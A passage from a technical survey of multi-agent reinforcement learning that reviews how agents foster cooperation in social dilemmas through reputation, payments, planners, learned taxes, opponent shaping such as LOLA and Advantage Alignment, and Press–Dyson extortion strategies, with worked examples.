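| Matching niceness (Eccles and colleagues) | Helps less in turn | The co-player's situation and actions |
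| Returning good or harm (Zhou and colleagues) | Harms the co-player until the account is settled | Everyone's actions and rewards |
| Fairness (Hughes and colleagues) | Fines whoever is ahead, if the game allows it | Everyone's rewards |
| Influence (Jaques and colleagues) | No particular response | How the co-player's actions depend on its own |

### Which kinds of agent change a population

In a larger population, a selfish learner meets many kinds of co-player and may be able to choose among them. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish learners with random partners learned to defect every time, while those that could pick their partners learned tit-for-tat. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that two partner-selection rules promote cooperation among policy-gradient learners,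 but only if behaviour in the population varies enough to give them a meaningful choice.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, added agents with moral rewards to a population of this kind. Sixteen learners chose partners by looking at everyone's last move, then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Besides selfish agents there were four prosocial types:

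- Utilitarian agents maximised the pair's total payoff.
- Kind agents earned a reward for every act of cooperation.
- Norm-following agents paid a penalty for defecting against anyone who had cooperated on the previous move.
- Equality-seeking agents earned more the closer the two payoffs were.

Each had an antisocial opposite. Every population contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

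Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, at around 70% by the end, but the selfish agent in them hardly changed. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more at first, then dropped back to about 10%. A majority of equality-seekers influenced the selfish agent most. It cooperated about 40% of the time, even though that population as a whole cooperated less than the one with a utilitarian majority.

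The payoffs may explain this. Two cooperators earn the same amount, as do two defectors, whereas a mismatch gives 4 to one player and 0 to the other. An equality-seeker therefore gets its full moral reward for making the same move as its partner and none otherwise. This crude reciprocity probably gave the selfish agent a reason to cooperate that it lacked with the utilitarians, who cooperated whatever it did. It also explains why influence stopped at 40%, because equality-seekers get the same moral reward from mutual defection and cooperated only about 40% of the time themselves.

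The norm-following agents did worst. They were penalised only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest partner was one that had just defected. They learned to seek out aggressive agents and cooperate with them, which rewarded those agents heavily without teaching them to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotaging.

### How few cooperators are enough

When players rarely meet the same partner twice, tit-for-tat has no previous move to copy. Reputation can still encourage cooperation, because a player who defects against one partner can then lose the help of the next. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied ten selfish learners who met at random and saw only whether their partner's reputation was good or bad. A central judge assigned reputations by stern judging, a rule that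 gives a good reputation to those who cooperate with good players or defect against bad ones, and a bad reputation to everyone else.

Theory predicted about 70% cooperation when the helper gives up 1 point and the other player gains 5, but the learners mostly defected. Defection is still stable under stern judging, because a reputation has no value until others act on it. The researchers then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents, programmed to cooperate only with players of good reputation. Once the fixed agents made up about 20% of the population, the remaining learners reliably learned to cooperate and adopted the same rule. Populations of other sizes needed about the same proportion of fixed agents.

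These fixed agents are reciprocators, and an equal number of unconditional cooperators would not have the same effect, because under stern judging anyone who cooperates with a bad player also gets a bad reputation. The result also depends heavily on the central judge. When the learners had to judge each other, filling half the population with fixed agents produced only 30% cooperation among the rest. Anastassacos and colleagues got much better results by also giving the learners an intrinsic reward for how well their own policy would do against itself. With this reward, 5% fixed agents were enough for at least 90% cooperation when there was a central judge, and 50% fixed agents produced 80% cooperation without one. But a designer who controls only the influencing agents cannot give the learners this reward.

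In some settings, fixed agents are unnecessary. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) used the same reputation rule in a game where a player who contributes loses 1 point and the partner gains 3. Simple learners reached stable cooperation with reputation alone, and fixed agents made no significant difference. The paper attributes this to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another possible reason is that each pair played 200 rounds in a row before changing partners, so defectors immediately suffered from their bad reputation.

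Raising cooperation in this way may still leave some people out. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, divided 50 learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. When all interactions were judged by the stern judging rule, the learners cooperated in a way that benefited both groups. When interactions between the groups were judged by a simpler rule, the learners often settled into a state where only the majority gained. A companion paper, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), finds that the minority cannot sustain cooperation if the majority always defects, although the majority can sustain it if the minority always defects. This suggests placing fixed agents in the majority first, but neither paper tests that approach.

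Other researchers have tried to replace a central judge with agents that learn how to assign reputations. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to give their neighbours reputations that made cooperation more rewarding than defection, but when the temptation to defect grew too strong, the cooperators died out. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise this method in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* because it multiplies each agent's payoffs, including losses, by a factor that rises with its reputation. An agent with a perfect reputation therefore loses twice as much from cooperating with a defector as an agent with a reputation of zero does.

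Song and colleagues' agent, COOPER, learns both how to judge others and how to act on reputations, using only the game's payoffs. They placed one COOPER agent among nine programmed players who defected by default but cooperated with anybody whose reputation was high enough. On their own, these players would all defect. COOPER learned to cooperate until its reputation passed their threshold. The programmed players then cooperated with it, and their own reputations rose. When COOPER was at the hub of the network, its neighbours passed these reputations on, and the programmed players also began to cooperate with each other.

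One trained agent was enough here, whereas the earlier experiment used 20% fixed agents. But its task was easier, because its co-players already had a rule for rewarding good reputations and it only had to trigger that rule. COOPER was rewarded only for its own gains. In a mixed population, it cooperated slightly less with the two unconditional cooperators than with the other agents. Song and colleagues think it refrained from always defecting against them only because other agents would have found out.

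## Paying and penalising other learners

An agent that influences others only through its own behaviour is limited to what the game lets it do to them. If it can also give them points, it can change their rewards directly, and a large enough bonus for cooperating should lead even a selfish learner to cooperate.

Training the payer is harder because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many games. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same game, so it accounts for the cost of paying but not the later benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* addresses this by adding a look-ahead step, in which the payer calculates how a payment will change the recipient's next learning update.

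### The look-ahead step

A payment changes the recipient's update, the update changes its behaviour, and the behaviour changes the payer's return. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the three rates of change. If m is the payment, θ₂ the recipient's parameter, q its probability of cooperating and V₁ the payer's return, then

dV₁/dm = dV₁/dq × dq/dθ₂ × dθ₂/dm.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and let q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ₂)), a logistic function that turns any value of θ₂ into a probability. When q is 0.2, a small increase in θ₂ raises q at a rate of q(1 − q) = 0.16. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 point whatever the payer does, so the gradient of its payoff is −0.16 and its next update makes it less cooperative. If the payer promises m points for cooperating, the gradient becomes

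0.16 × (m − 1).

At m = 2 the gradient is +0.16, so the recipient learns to cooperate as fast as it was learning to defect. Any promise above 1 point makes it learn to cooperate instead of defect.

The payer can now work out what a promise is worth. With a step size of δ, each extra point promised adds 0.16δ to the recipient's update, which raises q by about 0.16 × 0.16δ. The payer gains 3 points for each unit of q, so

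dV₁/dm = 3 × 0.16 × 0.16δ ≈ 0.077δ.

At δ = 1, a promise of 2 points raises q, the recipient's probability of cooperating, from 0.2 to about 0.23 after one update. Without the promise, q would fall to about 0.18. The difference is worth 0.15 points to the payer in the next round, but the promised payment averages 0.4 points because the recipient already cooperates a fifth of the time.

The payer accounts for the cost by subtracting c × m × q from its objective, where c is the weight it gives to its own spending. If c is 1, each extra point it promises costs 0.2 and brings in 0.077, so it promises nothing. It pays only if c is below about 0.38. But refusing to pay is short-sighted, because a recipient that cooperates every round is worth 3 points a round to the payer and needs a payment of only a little more than 1. The look-ahead step counts the benefit of one update for only one round, but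 the change in the recipient can last and build up.

Designers can correct for this by giving the cost a small weight. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* reports that the results are sensitive to this weight. If it is too large, payments fall to zero before either side has learned what effect the payments have. If it is zero, the payer may hand out points for nothing. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well.

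### What agents learned to pay for

The paper's agents, called LIO for "Learning to Incentivize Others", have two parts that learn separately. An ordinary policy learns from all the reward the agent receives, including payments. A second neural network sees what the other agents do and decides how much to pay each of them. The agents play a game, update their policies and play again. Each payer then adjusts its payments according to how well it did in the second game.

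*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that payments in this set-up do not come out of the payer's own reward. Their cost affects only how the payment network learns, so the payments add to the group's total reward.

In the Escape Room, one of the test games, a player earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other players pull a lever, and each player who pulls it loses 1 point. Ordinary learners either stood still or all headed for the door. LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 points with two players and one lever-puller, and 8 with three players and two lever-pullers. Ordinary learners with an extra "give reward" action sometimes solved the game too, but their results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if they rarely detected the delayed benefit of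 giving.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate with each other. The paper also proves that they do so when they can calculate their gradients exactly. But a LIO agent paired with a naive learner paid the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. With the payoffs in the example above, a payer that did this would earn 4 points, pay out a little over 1 and keep nearly 3. The recipient would get a little over 1 point, hardly more than it gets from mutual defection. A selfish payer has no reason to offer more, or to cooperate itself, unless the other agent can pay it too.

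Recipients can do even worse than that. In another version of the Escape Room, only the LIO agent could use the door, and its partner was an ordinary learner that could only pull the lever or stay put. The pair's total reward came close to the maximum of 9, but the partner's average reward, including payments, was below zero, which it could have got by staying put. According to the paper, the partner got used to pulling the lever while the payments were generous, and by the time they no longer made up for what it lost by pulling, it was exploring too little to change its behaviour.

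The LIO agents also played Cleanup in pairs, on small maps. They collected far more apples than ordinary learners or agents with the guilt term described earlier, and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally on their joint reward. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then wasted time competing for the same apples.

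To find out what the harvester was rewarding, the researchers regularly tested it with three scripted partners. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one only moved around in the river. At several points in the first 35,000 games, the harvester gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000 games, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner hardly ever missed by then, so the harvester no longer had practice in telling the two apart.

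This division of labour is about as unequal as it could be if only apples are counted. The cleaner's reward came from payments, which were capped at 2 points per step. The main result is the total number of apples the pair collected, so it does not show whether the cleaner got a fair share.

The payer needs to know a lot about the recipient. In the basic version, it has access to the recipient's parameters and learning rule. A decentralised version, which estimates the recipient's policy from its actions, also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. But the payer still has to know what the recipient observes, what rewards it gets and that it learns by reinforcement. The recipient also cannot refuse a payment.

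### A planner outside the game

A player that pays others encourages cooperation only for its own benefit. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) instead gives the payments to a planner that does not play and is trained to maximise the players' total payoff. The planner sees both players' moves and raises or lowers each player's reward by up to 3 points. It learns by the same look-ahead step, with a small penalty for intervening.

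The researchers trained pairs of simple learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken for 4,000 games, with each player starting at a 25% chance of cooperating. They then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 games. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
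|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Players who cooperate because they are paid may stop when the payments do. This happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players soon learned to defect again. In Chicken, one or both players returned to defecting in many runs, because a player does best by defecting against a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, the players needed payments only to start cooperating, and after the payments ended they kept earning about 3 points a round instead of 1.

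Cooperation that continues after the payments stop is not always good for the agent that received them, as the lever-puller in the Escape Room shows. An experimenter should also check that the players are still exploring alternatives, to rule out the possibility that they are cooperating only out of habit.

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner did not have to keep intervening much. A fine of f points for defecting changes a learner's gradient exactly as much as a reward of f points for cooperating, but how often the planner has to apply each depends on how often the player cooperates. At 20% cooperation, it would have to give the reward in 20% of rounds or impose the fine in 80%. At 90% cooperation, it would have to give the reward in 90% of rounds but impose the fine in only 10%. The planner learned to exploit this difference by rewarding cooperation at first and then switching to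 punishing defection. Its interventions shrank towards zero as defection became rare. By then, the players kept cooperating mostly because of the threat of a fine.

The planner did less well under tighter restrictions. When it could only move points from one player to the other, mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in the Stag Hunt. The spread between the Stag Hunt runs suggests that about seven of the ten succeeded and the rest failed completely. Baumann and colleagues explain that the best way to promote stag hunting is to make hunting together more attractive or foraging together less attractive. Either would require changing both players' payoffs in the same direction, which a transfer cannot do. When the planner had to estimate its gradients from sampled games, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, even though it handed out about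 four times as many points.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a planner of this kind for larger games, including Cleanup. The planner looks ahead through several of the agents' updates, then measures how the updated agents behave. Yang, Wang and colleagues report near-optimal cooperation among selfish agents in their simpler test games.

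### Planning for the whole course of learning

A planner can also account for everything its participants will learn, instead of only their next few updates. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained such a planner in two nested loops. In the inner loop, new participants start with random policies and learn while the planner's policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the planner changes its policy to raise the return it collected over the participants' entire course of learning. That return includes the full benefit of early spending, even when the benefit comes many updates later.

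One version of the planner calculates its gradient through every step of the participants' learning, which requires access to their inner workings. The other needs only its own results. It tries 256 slightly altered copies of its policy, lets participants learn with each, and moves its policy towards the copies that did best.

Balaguer and colleagues first tested both versions of the planner as players in 12 repeated two-player games, without payments. Both versions matched the best alternative strategy in 11 games and did much better than every alternative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The score was the planner's own return, so it is unclear whether the participants also gained.

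A further experiment explicitly aimed at welfare. Four participants with unequal endowments chose how much to put into a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and the planner decided how to divide it. If the planner divides the pool equally, a contributor gets back only 0.4 points for each point contributed, so a selfish participant contributes nothing. Dividing it in proportion to contributions raises that return to 1.6 points, so a participant gains by contributing.

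The learned planner achieved higher welfare than both of these rules. Since the proportional rule already makes full contribution the best choice, the planner's advantage probably came from getting participants to learn faster. They had only ten learning steps, and steeper rewards for contributing would have sped up their learning. The planner also did better in a test with 236 groups of people, although the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because participants dropped out.

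### Gifts from an agent's own earnings

With gifting, an agent can give away some of its own reward. This requires neither an outside planner nor a model of how others learn. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) added this option to several games, with gifts normally worth 10 points. Most of its experiments used a one-round Stag Hunt in which an agent that hunts alone loses points.

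In a one-round game, a gift provably lowers the giver's payoff whatever the other player does, so selfish learners give less and less and eventually stop. Gifting therefore leaves the game's stable outcomes unchanged. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection would still be the only stable outcome. In a Stag Hunt, which has two, gifts may affect which one the players reach.

Gifting had a modest effect. When a lone hunter lost 10 points, pairs of learners ended up hunting together in 19.0% of 1,024 runs with gifting and in none without it. When the loss was 6 points, gifting raised the rate from 8.6% to 21.4%. When the loss was 2 points, gifting slightly lowered the rate, from 25.4% to 22.0%, perhaps because the extra actions made the game harder to explore. With four players and a loss of 6 points, gifting raised the rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

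Wang and colleagues argue that early gifts make hunting less risky. But in a single round where both players choose at the same time, the recipient gets the gift whatever it does, so the gift does not reward hunting in particular. Gifts may help instead by disturbing early learning. To encourage a particular action, an agent has to make its payments depend on that action, as LIO agents do.

### Penalties that cost the punisher

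As with the fines in Harvest, punishing a defector usually lowers the punisher's own reward but benefits everyone, so deciding who should punish is also a social dilemma.

Designers have tried rewarding agents for punishing others. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) learn to predict what their group will disapprove of, and earn an intrinsic reward for sanctioning the same behaviour as everybody else. This kind of reward can outweigh the rewards of the game itself. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Tang, Kong and colleagues tested two agents with a reward for following the group's sanctions in the game Coins. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

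Tang and colleagues had agents punish according to a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to their policies. Before learning to play, each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt that agent most. It then fines harmful actions in proportion to their predicted harm. In one public goods game, contributing nothing drew the full fine, contributing a tenth of the endowment drew 79% of the full fine, and contributing everything drew none.

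The rule also depends on whether punishment has worked. If defection did not fall in half of the earlier periods, the agent punishes only half the time. In tests against a player that always defected, the agent punished heavily at first and then cut back. It also cut back against an ordinary PPO learner, in that case because the learner had started to cooperate.

In the standard version of this game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pool. Each contributed point is tripled and split equally, so every player receives 0.6 points and the contributor loses 0.4 points overall. Fines for not contributing outweigh this loss if each of the other four players imposes a fine of more than 0.1 points. In practice, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when punishing cost as much as 1.4 points, while fines of 0.2 worked only when punishing cost no more than 0.4.

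The method also got the best results in four grid games, but all the agents in those comparisons used it. Replacing the trained network with a random one cut the total reward in Coins from 24.6 to almost zero, so it matters a great deal which actions are fined. Punishing every time instead of adapting made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon had little to punish. Adapting saves the punisher reward mainly against players that do not respond. The dilemma over who should punish remains, because these agents punish only because their designers built them to, and a selfish agent would have a reason to opt out if it could.

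### Learned taxes

Taxes combine penalties and payments, and participants cannot opt out. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income tax rates in a simulated economy whose workers were also learning. The workers gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some earn more from building than others. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each simulated year, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers.

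The workers and planner learn together by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no look-ahead step, which makes training unstable. To stabilise it, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and trained the workers under highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise. Yang and colleagues argue that these measures are hard to tune. They report that their planner, which calculates how taxes will affect the workers' learning, achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity in the same economy.

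In a simple economy where each person makes only one decision, the AI Economist learned much the same taxes as Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal in that setting. In the full simulation with four workers, its taxes scored 8% higher than the Saez taxes on a welfare measure that gives more weight to the poor, and 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), compares the learned taxes with no taxes. With the learned taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity was 11% lower, so the product of the two was about 31% higher.

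The Saez formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect other workers. In the simulation, a higher tax on the second-highest bracket led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the income of workers far below that bracket. The learned taxes could reflect such effects.

These taxes made the economy more equal mainly by moving money between workers, and did not make the workers more generous. High earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare measure and on workers responding only in the ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers might, for example, emigrate. Zheng and colleagues say that their taxes are not ready for use in the real world.

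### When the rewards change

A payment that is large enough to encourage cooperation may become too small if the game's payoffs increase. If all the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are ten times larger, defecting gains a player 10 points instead of 1. In the worked example, a promise of 2 points would then leave the recipient with a gradient of 0.16 × (2 − 10) = −1.28, and it would learn to defect despite the payment.

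*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learned payments adapt when the scale of the rewards changes during training, for example when rewards grow fivefold or shrink to about 2% of their original size. LIO agents kept their level of cooperation in a four-player version of Coins, but cooperated much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two-player Coins and a 12-player version of Harvest. Agents that exchanged payments of a fixed size also did badly in almost every case.

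DRIVE has no payment size to set. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from. Suppose one player keeps defecting and earns 4, while the other keeps cooperating and earns 0. The difference is −4, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 4. Cooperating now gives a higher reward than defecting, whether the other player cooperates (3 points to 0) or defects (4 to 1). Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change which choice is better in either case.

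In the experiments, DRIVE agents kept cooperating as rewards grew, shrank or jumped. When rewards rose and fell in waves, cooperation dipped as rewards neared zero and the dilemma briefly disappeared, but cooperation soon recovered.

DRIVE gains this stability by requiring much more from the co-players. They must report their rewards truthfully, and a false report can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. A defector must also subtract the penalty from its own reward before learning from the result. A designer can build this into a group of agents, but someone else's selfish agent would do better to skip the subtraction.

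## Steering how another agent learns

A shaper influences a co-player's learning through play alone, because its moves become part of the experience that the co-player learns from. It does not need points to give away or the co-player's consent. The imitators and Reciprocators described earlier also influence learners this way, but their designers rewarded them for reciprocating. Most shapers learn only from the game's own payoff, and their training accounts for how the co-player will change in response. They may therefore learn to reciprocate without any extra reward, but they may also learn to exploit the co-player.

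Designers can account for the co-player's learning in three main ways when training the shaper. They can calculate the co-player's next update, treat its whole learning history as one long game, or adjust the shaper's updates according to how the shaper's actions affect the co-player. The choice depends mostly on what they can find out about the co-player.

### Calculating the next update

The method of Foerster and colleagues, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), uses the same look-ahead step as the paying agents in the previous section, with the shaper's moves in place of payments. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the co-player as it is now. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player has made one naive update, Δθ₂. For small updates, this gives the rule

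θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The first term after θ₁ is the naive update. The second term combines how much player 1 would gain from a change in the co-player's policy (∇₂V₁) with how player 1's policy changes the direction of the co-player's learning (∇₁∇₂V₂).

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term is zero, because player 1 cannot change how much the co-player gains by defecting. In the repeated game, the term can be nonzero, because player 1's move can depend on the co-player's previous move.

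Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability (1 + s)/2 after the co-player cooperates and (1 − s)/2 after it defects. At s = 0 player 1 is tossing a coin, and at s = 1 it is playing tit-for-tat. If the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round of a long game, its average payoff is

V₂ = 2.5 − q + 3s(q − 0.5).

The gradient over q is 3s − 1, so the co-player learns to defect when s is below one third and to cooperate when it is above. At s = 0, each unit of q adds 3 points to player 1's payoff, and each unit of s adds 3 to the co-player's gradient. The shaping term is therefore 9δη, which pushes s upwards. If q is 0.5, the naive term is zero, because player 1 cooperates half the time whatever s is. A naive learner would therefore leave s at 0, while a LOLA agent would raise it and start to reciprocate.

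Foerster and colleagues scored the game in years of prison, so mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pair averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

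To calculate the shaping term, LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, as well as second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples. An agent without access to the parameters can fit a model of the co-player's policy to its observed moves, but this works less well. In Coins, about 80% of the coins picked up by LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters were their own colour, compared with about 60% for LOLA agents using fitted models. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

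LOLA also treats the co-player as a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt to being steered. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's learning rule can push players away from a Nash equilibrium. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in a version of Chicken where both players lose 100 points if neither swerves. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because both tried driving straight on, which teaches most learners to swerve.

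### Treating the whole learning history as one game

LOLA looks only one update ahead. M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, plans over the co-player's entire course of learning, as the planner of Balaguer and colleagues does. M-FOS adds an outer game on top of the original, inner game. Each move in the outer game is a choice of the policy that the shaper will use for the next complete inner game, and the reward for that move is the shaper's return in that inner game. After each inner game, the co-player updates as usual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an outer game covers 100 of the co-player's updates, and then a new co-player starts from a random policy.

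Any general-purpose training method can then improve the outer policy; Lu and colleagues used PPO and a genetic algorithm. M-FOS therefore needs no second derivatives and no model of the co-player's learning rule. But it needs many practice co-players, because each outer game runs through a co-player's entire learning process. It also observes both players' current policies in the simple games.

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies between games and another to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a single network, SHAPER, whose memory lasts until a new co-player arrives. SHAPER can use both the co-player's latest actions, which it needs for reciprocity, and how the co-player has changed from game to game. In one test, the co-player stopped learning after two games, so SHAPER could no longer teach it and switched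 to exploiting its fixed policy. SHAPER scored −0.8 on average, compared with −1.25 without memory between games.

SHAPER learns by evolution strategies, a method that tests slightly altered copies of the agent. Balaguer and colleagues used the same method for their planner, the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper of the same family that lacked SHAPER's memory.

A shaper with long practice may also beat a new co-player by skill alone. In Coins, Khan and colleagues found that trained shapers could pick up every coin before a new co-player reached it, leaving the co-player little to learn from. They recommend checking that new co-players can still learn against an equally practised agent that does not shape.

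### Aligning advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a cheaper method from two assumptions about the co-player: that it learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their expected return. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more probable if its advantage for the agent, A¹, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ at time t with

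A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ,

where A² is the co-player's advantage and β is how strongly the co-player favours actions with higher returns. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. If it is positive, the extra term favours actions that help the co-player. If it is negative, the extra term favours actions that hurt the co-player.

In a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players have been cooperating half the time, for an average of 2 points each per round. For simplicity, advantages here include only points from the current round, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If both players cooperate in round one, the agent gets 3 points, an advantage of +1. If only the agent cooperates, it gets 0, an advantage of −2. In round two, if the agent cooperates, the advantage is −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the co-player.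 If it defects, these become +0.5 and −1.5.

| Round one | Agent's move in round two | Agent's own advantage | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Only the agent cooperated | Cooperate | −0.5 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Only the agent cooperated | Defect | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

The first extra term, for example, is 0.9 × (0.9 × 1) × 1.5 ≈ 1.2. Training would favour defection in both cases without the extra terms, but with them it favours tit-for-tat, which means cooperating after the co-player has cooperated and defecting after it has defected. The agents that Duque and colleagues trained on the repeated game learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

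The method needs no second derivatives, so it takes little more computation than ordinary training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for language models partly for this reason. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push players away from one as LOLA can. But the agent has to estimate the co-player's advantages, which requires information about the co-player's rewards.

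In a bargaining game, agents trained with PPO on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with each other, and a player that always claimed as much as possible could not exploit them.

### Choosing a design

| Method | What it needs from the co-player | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or a fitted model of them, payoffs and learning rule | Second derivatives |
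| M-FOS | Current policies in simple games, or records of play in larger ones | Many complete learning histories |
| SHAPER | Only what it observes during play | Many complete learning histories |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate advantages | A second set of value estimates |

If somebody else owns the agent being steered, SHAPER's requirements are the easiest to meet, provided the practice co-players learn in much the same way as that agent.

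A newer method also works from the shaper's own experience. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network, DUOS, to act as the shaper's learning rule. After each match, the network takes the shaper's observations, actions and rewards as input and outputs changes to the shaper's policy. The shaper has no access to the co-player's policy, parameters or rewards. In tournaments over five two-player games, DUOS had the highest average score, even against methods with access to that information.

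However, DUOS learned to cooperate partly from a prosocial reward. When it practised against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both returns. Against naive learners, they credited it only with its own return.

### Why the best strategy against a naive learner is extortion

A naive learner will accept any arrangement that gives it more reward than its alternatives. Like the selfish payer in the previous section, a selfish shaper therefore does best by leaving its co-player only slightly better off than if the co-player defected.

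Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a fixed strategy can enforce such an arrangement. If P is the payoff for mutual defection, an extortioner plays so that

extortioner's average − P = χ · (co-player's average − P),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. The relation holds however the co-player plays. If χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the co-player's.

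Press and Dyson use payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. One extortioner with χ = 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated;
- 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperated;
- 7/26 after only the co-player cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

If the co-player always cooperates, the long-run share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, x, satisfies x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11. The extortioner therefore averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points, and the co-player averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. The same calculation for other co-players gives the averages below.

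| How often the co-player cooperates | Extortioner's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An extortioner's co-player earns more the more it cooperates, so a co-player that follows its own gradient should end up cooperating all the time. This happened in every simulation Press and Dyson ran, though they did not prove that it always happens. In ten runs with χ = 5, the extortioner ended up with 3.94 points and the co-player with 1.59.

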